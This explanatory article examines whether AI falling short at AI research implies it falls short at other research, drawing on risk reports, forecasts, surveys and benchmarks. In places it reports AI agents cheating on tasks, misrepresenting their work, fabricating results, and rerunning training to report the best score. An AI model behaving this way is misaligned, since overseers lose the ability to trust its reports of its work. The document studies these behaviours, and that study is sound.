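# Whether AI that falls short at AI research also falls short at other research

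## The argument and its terms

AI research is the work of finding and testing better ways to build AI systems, from choosing a question to judging the result. The industry usually calls it AI research and development, or AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines the term as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". AI now does part of this work, mostly as agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own, running code and using tools. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but still sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or need a person to step in.

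Some people treat this mixed record as a guide to the rest of science. AI developers know AI research better than any other field and have strong reasons to automate it. If their systems still cannot do it as well as people can, the reasoning goes, those systems are unlikely to match people at research in biology, economics or anything else. Written out, the argument has three lines:

1. If AI were human-level in any field of research, it would be human-level in AI research.
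2. AI is not human-level in AI research.
3. Therefore AI is not human-level in any field of research.

Line 1 is the ordering premise and line 2 is the shortfall premise. "Human-level" means as good as a particular group of human researchers at a particular piece of work. A full statement of a human-level claim also specifies the help, time and cost allowed.

The argument has a valid form, modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; so not P), which means that anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. The ordering premise usually rests on the claim that AI will reach human level in AI research no later than in any other field. If AI falls short of human level in AI research today, then it has not yet reached that level there, and so has not reached it in any other field. This step assumes only that AI keeps an ability once it has it.

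The argument is valid, so if its conclusion is false, at least one of its premises is false. A single field in which AI is human-level while it still falls short at AI research would refute the ordering premise. This is why AI's recent proofs of famous open conjectures are relevant to the argument.

The word "any" in line 3 makes the conclusion strong and easy to refute. A weaker version concludes only that AI is unlikely to be human-level in a given field, picked without special knowledge of it. This version needs only the weaker premise that AI usually reaches human level in AI research first, and it can hold despite a few exceptions. But it doesn't imply that there is probably no field in which AI is human-level. If there were twenty fields, each with an independent 5% chance that AI is human-level, the probability that AI is human-level in at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.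 Abilities in different fields probably rise together, which would lower this figure, but not necessarily below 50%.

### Who has made the argument

The three lines do not seem to appear together in print. The closest published argument is in the *Risk Report* that the AI company Anthropic issued in February 2026. The report assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might automate research in what it called key domains, such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare and AI itself. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to automate such research fully. It used AI research, which it described as the domain it understood best, as an "early proxy" for the others. Anthropic concluded from the model's limits that the risk of catastrophe by this route was very low.

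The evaluation group METR examined this reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In METR's restatement, Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, so the risk from its automating any kind of R&D was very low. METR thought the proxy claim "likely to be correct" but found no explicit argument for it. It suggested that such an argument could use, for example, comparisons of AI with human experts in several fields or first-hand accounts from experts who had tried to automate their own work. METR had not looked deeply into the claim because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity. It accepted the low rating on other grounds, including that, months after the model's release, there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field. That is direct evidence about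 other fields and does not depend on the ordering premise.

Anthropic's case is also narrower than the three lines, because it concerns only full automation in domains where fast progress could be dangerous. Its conclusion could still hold if a model matched good mathematicians at proving theorems. The case has since become harder to make. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that the company expressed noticeably less conviction in its next assessment, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

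Other works state the premises separately. Chan and colleagues write that AI R&D "may well be automated before most other work", which is a hedged form of the ordering premise. They also allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains, such as cyber and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, so their claim cannot be extended to all other work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) attributes the ordering to effort, on the grounds that developers are trying to automate AI research now and will turn to most other work afterwards. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) supports the shortfall premise with two case studies in which agents failed to produce, on their own, machine-learning papers of the caliber of top conference submissions. None of these works infers that AI falls short in every field.

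### A similar argument that is invalid

Another conditional about AI research and other fields is in circulation, and people can easily mistake it for the ordering premise. It comes from Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *Automating AI Research*, an essay of May 2026, Clark argued that AI can already automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and gave a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. Clark also wrote that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. When a reader asked whether all forms of research would follow, Clark answered that if AI pushes the frontier of AI research forward through paradigm-shifting insights, then we should expect the same in other fields. (Clark added a second condition, about how quickly a field can learn from its experiments.)

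The two conditionals point in opposite directions:

- Ordering premise: if AI succeeds in field X, it succeeds in AI research.
- Clark's conditional: if AI succeeds in AI research, in the sense of paradigm-shifting insights, it succeeds in field X.

Combined with the ordering premise, the observation that AI has not succeeded in AI research implies that it will fail in X, but combined with Clark's conditional, it implies nothing about X. Inferring failure in X from the conditional would be denying the antecedent. It is the same mistake as reasoning that if it rains the street gets wet, it has not rained, and so the street must be dry, when a passing cleaning truck may have wet it. Clark did not make this mistake. The conditional does imply that if AI proved unable to make such advances in some field it covers, AI would be unable to make them in AI research.

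Failure at AI research is still some evidence of failure at other research, though often weak. Suppose success in AI research would guarantee success in another field, X. Let r and x be the probabilities of success in AI research and in X before any evidence comes in. Failure in AI research rules out the cases in which AI succeeds at both, so the probability of success in X drops from x to (x − r)/(1 − r). If x is 0.30 and r is 0.05, it drops to about 0.26. When success in AI research was unlikely to begin with, failure there is only weak evidence about other fields.

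### The argument in terms of probability

Few people would defend the ordering premise as a law without exceptions, so the argument is more useful in a form that allows for degrees. Let H stand for "AI is human-level in field X" and F for "AI falls short at AI research". Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H once we have observed F:

P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) / [P(H) × P(F | H) + P(not H) × P(F | not H)]

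Suppose the prior probability that AI is human-level in X, P(H), is 0.30. If AI is not human-level in X, it very probably falls short at AI research too, so let P(F | not H) be 0.95. Let q be the remaining term, P(F | H), which is the probability that AI falls short at AI research even though it is human-level in X.

A believer in the ordering premise who allows for rare exceptions might set q at 0.05. The top of the fraction is then 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 and the bottom is 0.015 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.68, which leaves a probability of about 2%. Someone who thinks that the two abilities often come apart might set q at 0.5. The top becomes 0.15, the bottom 0.815, and the answer about 18%. Other values fill in the range:

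| q: chance of falling short at AI research despite being human-level in X | Probability that AI is human-level in X, given the shortfall |
|---|---|
| 0 (the ordering premise without exceptions) | 0% |
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 18% |
| 0.95 (the shortfall carries no information about X) | 30% |

The dispute is about the value of q. Two people who agree on the prior, the shortfall and the rest of the arithmetic can still reach results that differ by a factor of about eight if they disagree about q.

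The value of q may differ between fields. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, predicts that scientific autonomy will be "domain-conditioned rather than universal" and that computational fields will reach fuller automation earlier. If so, q could be low for a laboratory science, where AI would have to handle physical work as well as everything that is hard about AI research, and high for a formal science such as mathematics.

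The prior also matters, because it should include any direct evidence about X. Suppose that AI's results in X had already raised P(H) to 0.90. After the shortfall at AI research, P(H) would still be 0.83 if q is 0.5, and 0.32 even if q is 0.05. An inference from AI research is therefore most useful for fields in which nobody has tested AI properly.

### What "human-level" means

The calculation assumes that "human-level" in a field has an agreed meaning, but the term doesn't specify which humans the AI is compared with, what unit of work is compared, how much human direction the AI gets, or what the work costs and how long it takes.

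The human standard varies widely between documents. Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher on its own staff. The threshold in the company's recommendations to the industry is the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers", and an agent could match the entry-level researcher but fall far short of such a team. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* measured agents against the papers that researchers submit to top conferences.

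The same model, held to the same human standard, can pass or fail depending on whether the unit of work is one result, a project or a whole job. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on an internal suite of scaled-down research tasks, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence with an entry-level researcher at any score below 0.6. Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could fully replace such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). It reported that none of them thought this more likely than not. The staff said the model could not manage week-long ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the organizational context that people use to set priorities. The survey is thin evidence. METR noted that five respondents had first answered differently, that one of the five never directly gave the negative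 answer, and that the lowest option was "under 50%", which does not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% one. Still, the gap between tasks and the job is plausible. Anthropic itself said the model might be approaching parity on well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria while remaining far from able to take over all of the company's AI research.

Research systems also differ in how much people direct them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) tabulates what people supplied to each of several systems. In its entry for the biomedical systems Co-Scientist and FutureHouse, people set the research goal and ran the laboratory experiments, and the AI ranked hypotheses in between. In the paper's own system, people supplied a field, rules of procedure and computing power, and the agents came up with the problems as well as the proofs, code and drafts, though human review of the output was incomplete.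 Calling both "AI doing research" hides how people and AI divided the work. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that specifies the level of human supervision. The share of the company's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Requiring AI to do research with no direction at all would be too strict, because human researchers do not meet that standard either. The blog post *AI Can’t Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* (2025) imagines a physicist who raises a child on physics until the child becomes a physicist too, and asks whether the child was ever autonomous. It also notes that public agencies fund scientists whose problems they like. A fair comparison gives the AI about as much direction as the human gets. An AI that works under direction can still be important. METR pointed out that AI progress could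 still speed up massively if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people kept charge of the overall direction. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* likewise warns that measuring how well AI does research on its own gives a poor idea of how fast a company is accelerating.

Whether AI outperforms humans at a task can depend on the limits on time and money. In a test that Clark describes, Anthropic has its models speed up the code that trains a small language model. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast; Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is far above human level if the human stops after a day, but the test doesn't show what a good team could do in a month. The limits can also favor humans. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some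 research debugging problems that experienced researchers solve, given hours or days. Cost also affects the consequences. Chan and colleagues' estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers assumes expert-level AI that costs about as much to run as today's systems.

These choices matter because the argument is valid only if "human-level" means the same thing in all three lines. If the evidence for the shortfall premise shows that AI cannot do the whole job of an AI researcher without direction, the conclusion is that AI cannot do the whole job of a researcher in any other field without direction. An AI that proves an open conjecture given to it by a mathematician does not contradict this conclusion, since finding one proof is only part of a mathematician's job. But the conclusion also gives no reason to doubt that AI can find such proofs. Using a shortfall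 in whole jobs to conclude that AI cannot match people at producing single results would change the meaning of "human-level" partway through the argument.

### The parts of research

Research is easier to discuss in parts: choosing a question, designing a study, carrying it out, judging the result and reporting it. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and arrived at a similar list of six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analyzing results, communication and studying other work. Studying other work mainly informs the choice of question and the design. The interviewees' forecasts are now old, but their views on which parts would be hard to automate have held up better. They expected AI to take over coding and debugging first. They thought high-level planning and interpreting results would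 be harder to automate, and they disagreed about detailed planning, such as working out an adviser's idea for a project.

In AI research, carrying out a study is largely research engineering: writing code, running experiments and fixing faults. The other parts depend more on research taste, the ability to judge which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Clark's distinction between AI engineering and AI research is roughly the same. *Agon* (2026), which presents a research system meant to work across all disciplines, describes the model as weak at generating hypotheses, designing experiments and evaluating output, and attributes this to a lack of the tacit knowledge that human researchers gain over years of practice. Reporting can also go wrong independently of the other parts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorted the failures in 800 agent runs, on 100 tasks from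 seven domains, into 45 patterns by the stage at which they appeared and their underlying cause. Rates of fabrication varied substantially between systems, and the study concluded that scoring only the final output systematically misses failures that show up in the files an agent leaves behind. An agent whose write-up seems human-level may therefore still do the research less well than a human.

Researchers may repeat parts of the list or do them out of order. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, experts found the agents' initial hypotheses cogent and interesting, and the agents handled the engineering. But when experiments falsified those hypotheses, the agents struggled to turn to new approaches and could not back out of failing ones. They could choose a reasonable question at the start but were much worse at choosing again after a bad result, which is what a long project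 mostly requires.

The value of q depends on which part of the research AI falls short at. A failure in any one part keeps AI from doing the whole job of an AI researcher, but the same failure may matter little in another field. If a mathematician supplies the question and a proof checker (a program, such as Lean, that verifies every step of a formal proof) evaluates the answer, an agent with poor research taste can still make a lot of progress, so q is high for that kind of work. If the agent has to decide what would count as an answer and notice when its approach has failed, the weakness that holds it back in AI research will probably hold it back there too.

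## Why AI research might be automated first, or last

People might expect AI to reach human level in AI research before other fields because they think AI research is easier for AI, or because they think AI companies are trying harder to automate it. The published case for this ordering rests mainly on companies' effort, so it depends on their priorities, which can change, and on how much difficulty extra effort can overcome.

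### The case for "first"

Daniel Paleka's post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that the companies competing to lead in AI all mainly aim to automate their own research, because progress on that speeds up later progress on everything else. As long as this automation keeps making a company much faster, the company has little reason to work on unrelated abilities, except to raise or earn money. Paleka used this to explain why, in 2025, the only competent agents were coding agents, and why people seemed to notice more AI progress the more their work resembled an AI researcher's.

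If AI is slow to take over teaching, that may be because nobody has tried very hard to automate it. Companies have been pushing on AI research all along, so Paleka thinks it would be odd if easy gains remained there, and treats delays in that field as signs of real difficulty. This part of the post best supports the inference from AI research to other research, because if AI falls short where developers have tried hardest, it seems unlikely to succeed in fields that have received little of their effort.

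AI companies are also better equipped to automate AI research than any other job. Most of an AI researcher's work happens at a keyboard, so a company can record what its own staff do and train models to imitate them, which it can't do for chemists or historians it doesn't employ. CSET describes a "dual advantage" of researchers at the leading companies: they know which tasks suit their models, and they think of their own work when they develop and test new models. One company employee at CSET's workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks that reward a model for doing well), far more than the employee could have made by hand.

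Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One who worked at a leading AI company said such companies have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI". Another suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries.

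Light regulation is another reason to expect AI research to be automated early. A company can let an agent design and launch a training run without outside approval, while a drug trial needs official approval. But such rules mostly limit how AI may be used, while "human-level" describes its ability. An AI that isn't allowed to run a drug trial could still be excellent at designing one. Regulation affects ability only indirectly, by leaving developers with less data and practice in the regulated field.

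The claim about priorities is open to dispute. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the research group Epoch AI points out that the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on R&D labor, and expects AI companies to earn more by automating ordinary office work than by building brilliant researchers. A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show growing revenue to do so. Paleka's exception for earning money could therefore be large. Investment in coding agents doesn't settle the matter, because they are both a product that companies sell and a tool for AI research, and both views predict heavy investment in them.

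People outside AI companies are also working to apply AI to other fields. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to sell AI to customers who would find uses for it in the fields they know. A mathematician or biologist can build a scaffold around a commercial model without waiting for the developer to take an interest. The companies' lack of expertise in other fields is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears.

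### Abilities that nobody has drawn out

Paleka predicted that, for a year or two, publicly available models would be "severely underelicited" in tasks unrelated to AI R&D, because the most talented developers would be working on abilities that help with AI R&D. A model is underelicited at a task if it could do much better with training, tools or instructions that nobody has yet given it.

The prediction comes from a history of AI training in three phases. At first, developers trained each system for a particular task, or even wrote code for it. From about 2019 to 2023, they trained models on broad data from the internet, and abilities improved across the board, mostly without anyone targeting them. Since then, improvement has again depended on the data and practice environments developers choose, so the abilities they don't target fall behind. Paleka expected reinforcement learning to carry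 over to new tasks to some extent, but less than training on broad data did, because the remaining abilities are more specialized and less related to one another. When companies turn to other work, the change is more sudden for a teacher or novelist than it was for an AI researcher.

If this is right, AI's weak results in a neglected field show what released models do today, but they are poor evidence of what the same models could do after a few months of concentrated work. The ordering premise then holds for AI's performance at a given moment partly because nobody has looked for exceptions. Someone who put real effort into a single field might find an exception quickly.

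Companies never neglected mathematics in this way. Field and colleagues note that an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while Paleka was describing coding as the industry's focus. Companies had their own reasons to train models on mathematics, including that proposed answers can be checked quickly and reliably. Paleka's argument therefore gives less reason to expect AI research to be automated before mathematics than before, say, archaeology.

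### Trying harder and being easier

Even if AI research is about as hard to automate as other computer-based work, AI may master it first because AI companies will try to automate it earlier and have more relevant data and knowledge. In that case, the order would not be evidence about the nature of AI research. If chemists who wanted new catalysts had founded the same companies, chemistry might have come first.

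The more ability transfers between fields, the less developers' priorities affect which field is automated first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching human level in a field takes a fixed amount of work, and that developers put five units of work a year into AI research and one into mathematics. If work on one field does nothing for the other, mathematics comes first only if it needs less than a fifth as much work as AI research. If half of the work on each field also counts toward the other, AI research advances by 5.5 units a year and mathematics by 3.5, so mathematics comes first if it needs less than about 64% as much work.

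A shortfall in AI research is most informative about other fields if ability transfers well, because performance in AI research then reflects what AI can do in general. But if ability transfers well, concentrating on AI research gives it only a small lead, and AI can do better in a field that is somewhat easier in itself. Anyone who infers a shortfall in other fields from one in AI research therefore has to show that those fields are not much easier for AI, and cannot do so by arguing from companies' priorities.

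### The milestones in AI 2027

The best-known forecast built around automating AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence. In its supplement *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that AI would become a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimated when three further milestones would follow. They first estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no additional computing power for training. They then estimated how much the AI at each milestone would speed up that work.

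| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date | Speed-up of AI software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder but faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
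| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

The speed-ups shorten the schedule. At 250 times the human pace, 95 years of work takes about four and a half months. Kokotajlo and Lifland were very unsure how long people alone would need to close that last gap. Their 80% interval ran from 2.4 years to a million years.

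Much of the table's order, with AI research early and everything else at the end, follows from the definitions of the milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that a superhuman coder cannot arrive after a superhuman AI researcher, because coding is part of AI research. Likewise, an AI that beats people at every cognitive task cannot arrive before one that beats them at AI research, which is itself a cognitive task. The table therefore doesn't establish the ordering premise, which is about the first field AI masters, because its final milestone marks only when AI masters the last one. The sequence would be the same if AI had overtaken every mathematician and historian years before it became a superhuman coder.

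The forecast makes the substantial assumption that better software can close whatever gaps remain in other fields. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected general abilities to improve alongside AI research, and an automated research workforce to quickly supply whatever was still missing. CSET's workshop participants disagreed about a similar assumption. Some thought it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI R&D would succeed at many other tasks, while others expected it to need costly new data for each field. It is therefore conceivable, according to CSET's report, that a company could fully automate AI R&D and still lack the data to make much use of its systems elsewhere. In that case, AI research would be automated long before many other fields.

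The forecast also shows how hard it is to rank abilities by difficulty. Its 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or nearly one, was based partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines, and vice versa. Kokotajlo and Lifland extended it to a "general inability to guess which skills will turn out to be harder". They were comparing two parts of a single job, both of which they knew well, so ranking AI research against biology or economics should be even harder.

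The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a December 2025 update, moved the expected date of full coding automation three to five years later. It also added a milestone for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and placed it in the stage after full automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project called the model's translation from AI research ability to general ability "very rough", so the model is weak evidence about when AI will master any other field.

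### The case for "late"

Epoch AI argues that by the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, it could probably already do a wide range of more routine jobs. Reasoning models are good at abstract thinking, but Epoch AI argues that people who therefore expect AI to automate science first underestimate how much else research involves. It checked this against a US government-sponsored survey of what people do in their jobs. Of 14 tasks listed for medical scientists, it judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, and for only one of the five most important. It then had the model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and concluded that much of the work takes either physical handling or what it calls agency, such as operating software independently and coordinating with a team. Researchers also have to keep a complicated project coherent over a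 long time.

The medical example makes AI research look harder to automate than it is, because most AI research doesn't need a laboratory bench. But AI research still requires agency and sustained work on long projects, and Anthropic's staff found Claude Opus 4.6 weak at both.

The ordering premise can be true even if Epoch AI is entirely right, because Epoch AI compares research with jobs such as retail sales and real estate, whereas the premise is about the order among research fields. Research could be among the last kinds of work that AI takes over, and AI research could still be the first field of research it takes over. Epoch AI's own list of requirements gives some reason to expect AI research to come first, since a biologist needs the same persistence and coordination as an AI researcher and also has to handle samples.

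A different argument that AI research will be automated late does cast doubt on the premise. AI companies want models that are good at chemistry, law and fiction as well as code. Making a model better at chemistry takes enough expertise in chemistry to know which problems matter to chemists, tell a sound answer from a plausible one, and notice what the model keeps getting wrong. If complete AI research includes improving models in every field, it requires expertise in every field, so AI cannot reach human level in all of AI research until it has done so in each of the other fields.

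The way people improve models counts against a strict version of this containment argument. People can improve a model's fiction without being good novelists, by training it on existing fiction and paying writers for examples and judgments. An AI doing AI research could use the same methods to improve a model's chemistry, although if it relied on human chemists for every judgment, it would not be automating that part of the work. It could also learn some chemistry when it needed to. To match human AI researchers, an AI probably has to learn new subjects from limited experience about as well as they do. If so, AI research requires the ability to learn other fields rather than mastery of them, and AI would reach human level in those fields soon *after* it does in AI research.

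The containment argument covers more kinds of research when AI research is defined more broadly. CSET's definition includes data collection and the design and manufacture of better hardware, where these improve AI. An AI that was human-level at all of these would also have to be human-level at chip engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast concerns software, meaning algorithms and data, so the AI research it describes contains much less. A broad definition makes the shortfall premise easy to defend, because AI only has to fail at one of many parts, but it weakens the ordering premise for the same reason. Someone who defines AI research broadly to establish the shortfall, and narrowly to argue that it comes first, is using the same term for two different things.

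If AI research contains chemistry, then an AI that succeeds at AI research will also succeed at chemistry, as in Clark's conditional. But an AI that fails at AI research could still succeed at chemistry, because the failure may come from a part of the work that has nothing to do with chemistry.

### What AI researchers have forecast

If AI researchers thought AI would master their own field first, that would be some evidence for the premise. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed them several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported those of 2,778 researchers in 2023. The table gives the number of years from each survey until the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

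| Survey | What AI would be able to do | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, and come up with the theorems | 43 |
| 2016 | Take over the job of AI researcher | 80 to 124, depending on the region where respondents had studied |
| 2023 | Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 12 |
| 2023 | Given a question in machine learning, do a study and write a paper good enough for such a conference | 19 |
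| 2023 | Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, and come up with the theorems | 22 |
| 2023 | Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

In 2016 respondents seemed to expect AI to master mathematics research decades before AI research, whereas in 2023 they expected it to produce a machine-learning paper slightly before publishable theorems. This difference doesn't show that they changed their minds, because the 2016 figures compare a task in mathematics with the whole job of an AI researcher. Respondents give much later dates for jobs than for tasks, even when the questions mean nearly the same thing. In 2023 they expected machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain this gap.

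The wording of the question matters just as much. For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked some respondents when AI would have a 50% chance of taking over the AI researcher's job, and the median individual answer was in 50 years. It asked others how likely this was within 50 years, and the median was 10%. When answers differ this much, a three-year difference between the forecasts for a machine-learning paper and a theorem is no evidence of which will be automated first.

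Like-for-like comparisons of jobs don't suggest that AI research will be automated first either. In the 2016 answers that AI Impacts published, the typical forecast for a 50% chance of automation was 10 years for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that forecasts for AI researchers had moved earlier since 2016, while those for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had moved later. Yet when the 2023 survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under "Computer and Mathematical", followed by 77 under life, physical and social science. Many AI researchers evidently expect work like their own, and the rest of science, to be automated late.

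In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This definition removes much of Paleka's reason for expecting AI research to be automated first, because a neglected task counts as feasible if a year of concentrated work would be enough. It does not remove the advantage a task has from earlier years of effort. With current priorities set aside, respondents still expected machine-learning papers and publishable theorems to become feasible at close to the same time.

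In more recent interviews by Field and colleagues, participants converged on the expectation that AI agents would become more capable at coding and mathematics first, and eventually at AI development. One described a model that is really good at coding as "almost already very good" at machine-learning R&D. Others were less confident about the last step. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often thought having the ideas would be harder to automate. The sample was small and not random, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. Still, the expectation that mathematics comes before AI development contradicts the ordering premise in its general form, and many of the interviewees were among the people best placed to judge how hard AI research is.

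### The order so far

Events have followed the interviewees' order. AI first took over most of the coding inside the leading companies. By late 2026 it had also proved famous open conjectures, a kind of problem that survey respondents in 2023 had expected to take 27 years. They had expected a conference-quality machine-learning paper eight years sooner, but in the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents working on their own did not produce papers of that standard. The comparison is reasonably fair because both survey questions were about producing a result for a given problem, not doing a researcher's whole job.

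Outsiders may misjudge the order in which AI automates different kinds of research. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer about release plans, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Companies have good reason to announce a famous proof but keep a better training method secret, so some of the apparent lag in AI research could be due to delayed disclosure.

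Mathematics is nevertheless a counterexample to the ordering premise, so the premise is false as a general rule about single results. It remains untested for whole jobs, because AI has not yet taken over the entire job of a researcher in mathematics or in AI.

A narrower claim is still plausible, namely that AI will probably reach human level in AI research before it does in fields that are at least as hard for AI and less important to AI companies. Many laboratory sciences seem to fit this description, since they require the same judgment and persistence as AI research, plus physical work. The claim assumes that companies keep their present priorities and that nobody else makes a comparable effort in the other field. It also requires an independent reason to think the other field is at least as hard, and the evidence suggests that mathematics is easier for AI.

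## Tests in which AI agents fell short at AI research

The shortfall premise, that AI is not human-level at AI research, has better support than the ordering premise. During 2026 several groups gave AI agents machine learning research tasks and compared the results with human work, and the agents usually did worse. But the groups used different kinds of tasks, human standards and models, so the case for a shortfall is much stronger in some parts of AI research than in others.

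### How a test can rule out replacement

Wijk, Lin and colleagues explained the reasoning behind most of these tests in *RE-Bench* (2024). If an agent could do the work of expert AI researchers, it should do roughly as well as they do on samples of that work, given the same resources and conditions. An agent that does much worse probably can't replace them, so poor results support the shortfall premise. But an agent might match the experts on every sample and still fail at parts of the job that the samples leave out, so good results don't refute the premise for the whole job.

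The researchers, mostly from METR, built seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster or training a small language model to answer questions. Each participant, human or AI, received a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs (graphics chips that AI developers use for training) and a way to score progress. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The AI agents used the models o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

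Whether the agents or the experts did better depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours split among separate attempts, counting only the best attempt, the experts scored twice as high. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, and although most of these scored close to zero, a few were excellent. Both models found faster versions of the chip program than any of the nine experts who worked on it.

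The comparison was therefore evidence against replacing experts only when the time budget was long. Wijk and colleagues also noted that their tasks were smaller than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and quicker feedback. Agents have since beaten experts on several other fixed-metric tasks, which a program scores by a single number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists some of them, including speeding up the training of a small language model. Once agents do as well as experts on a task, it can no longer show that AI falls short, and testing whether AI still does requires a harder task.

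Agents still fell short on some fixed-metric tasks in early 2026. In PostTrainBench, described in Clark's newsletter (*ImportAI 449*), agents had ten hours on one H100 to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched models. Human teams that had trained the same models reached 51.1%. However, the time and hardware limits applied only to the agents, so the comparison doesn't meet the equal conditions that the rule-out reasoning requires.

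### Rediscovering a published method

Matching a real discovery is a harder task. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can find a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as the technique to match. SDPO is a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Post-training is the further training that a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

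The test used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had ever seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. This meant doing the whole research cycle, from having an idea and implementing it to analyzing the results and trying again.

Only Sol improved on the baseline. Owen and Bye expressed its improvement as a share of SDPO's:

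share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, an agent that scored 53.5 would have a share of 35%. Sol achieved that share on a generous assessment. But Sol's method made each training step much slower, so Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. They also counted only improvement within the scope of the task, which excluded gains from rerunning the same training. On this basis Sol's share was 15%.

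The 15% is the better measure of how useful Sol's method was, because developers pay for training time. Neither figure measures invention. Sol seems to have got its improvement by copying earlier methods it had access to, so its result as a test of discovery was close to zero.

Training involves chance, so two runs of the same method will score slightly differently. A careful researcher repeats the run and reports the average. Sol and Fable 5, struggling to make progress, reran nearly identical training and benefited from the best scores. Taking the best score can make even a method with no effect look better, and more reruns increase the apparent gain. If chance alone makes such a method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true score on average, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points above it.

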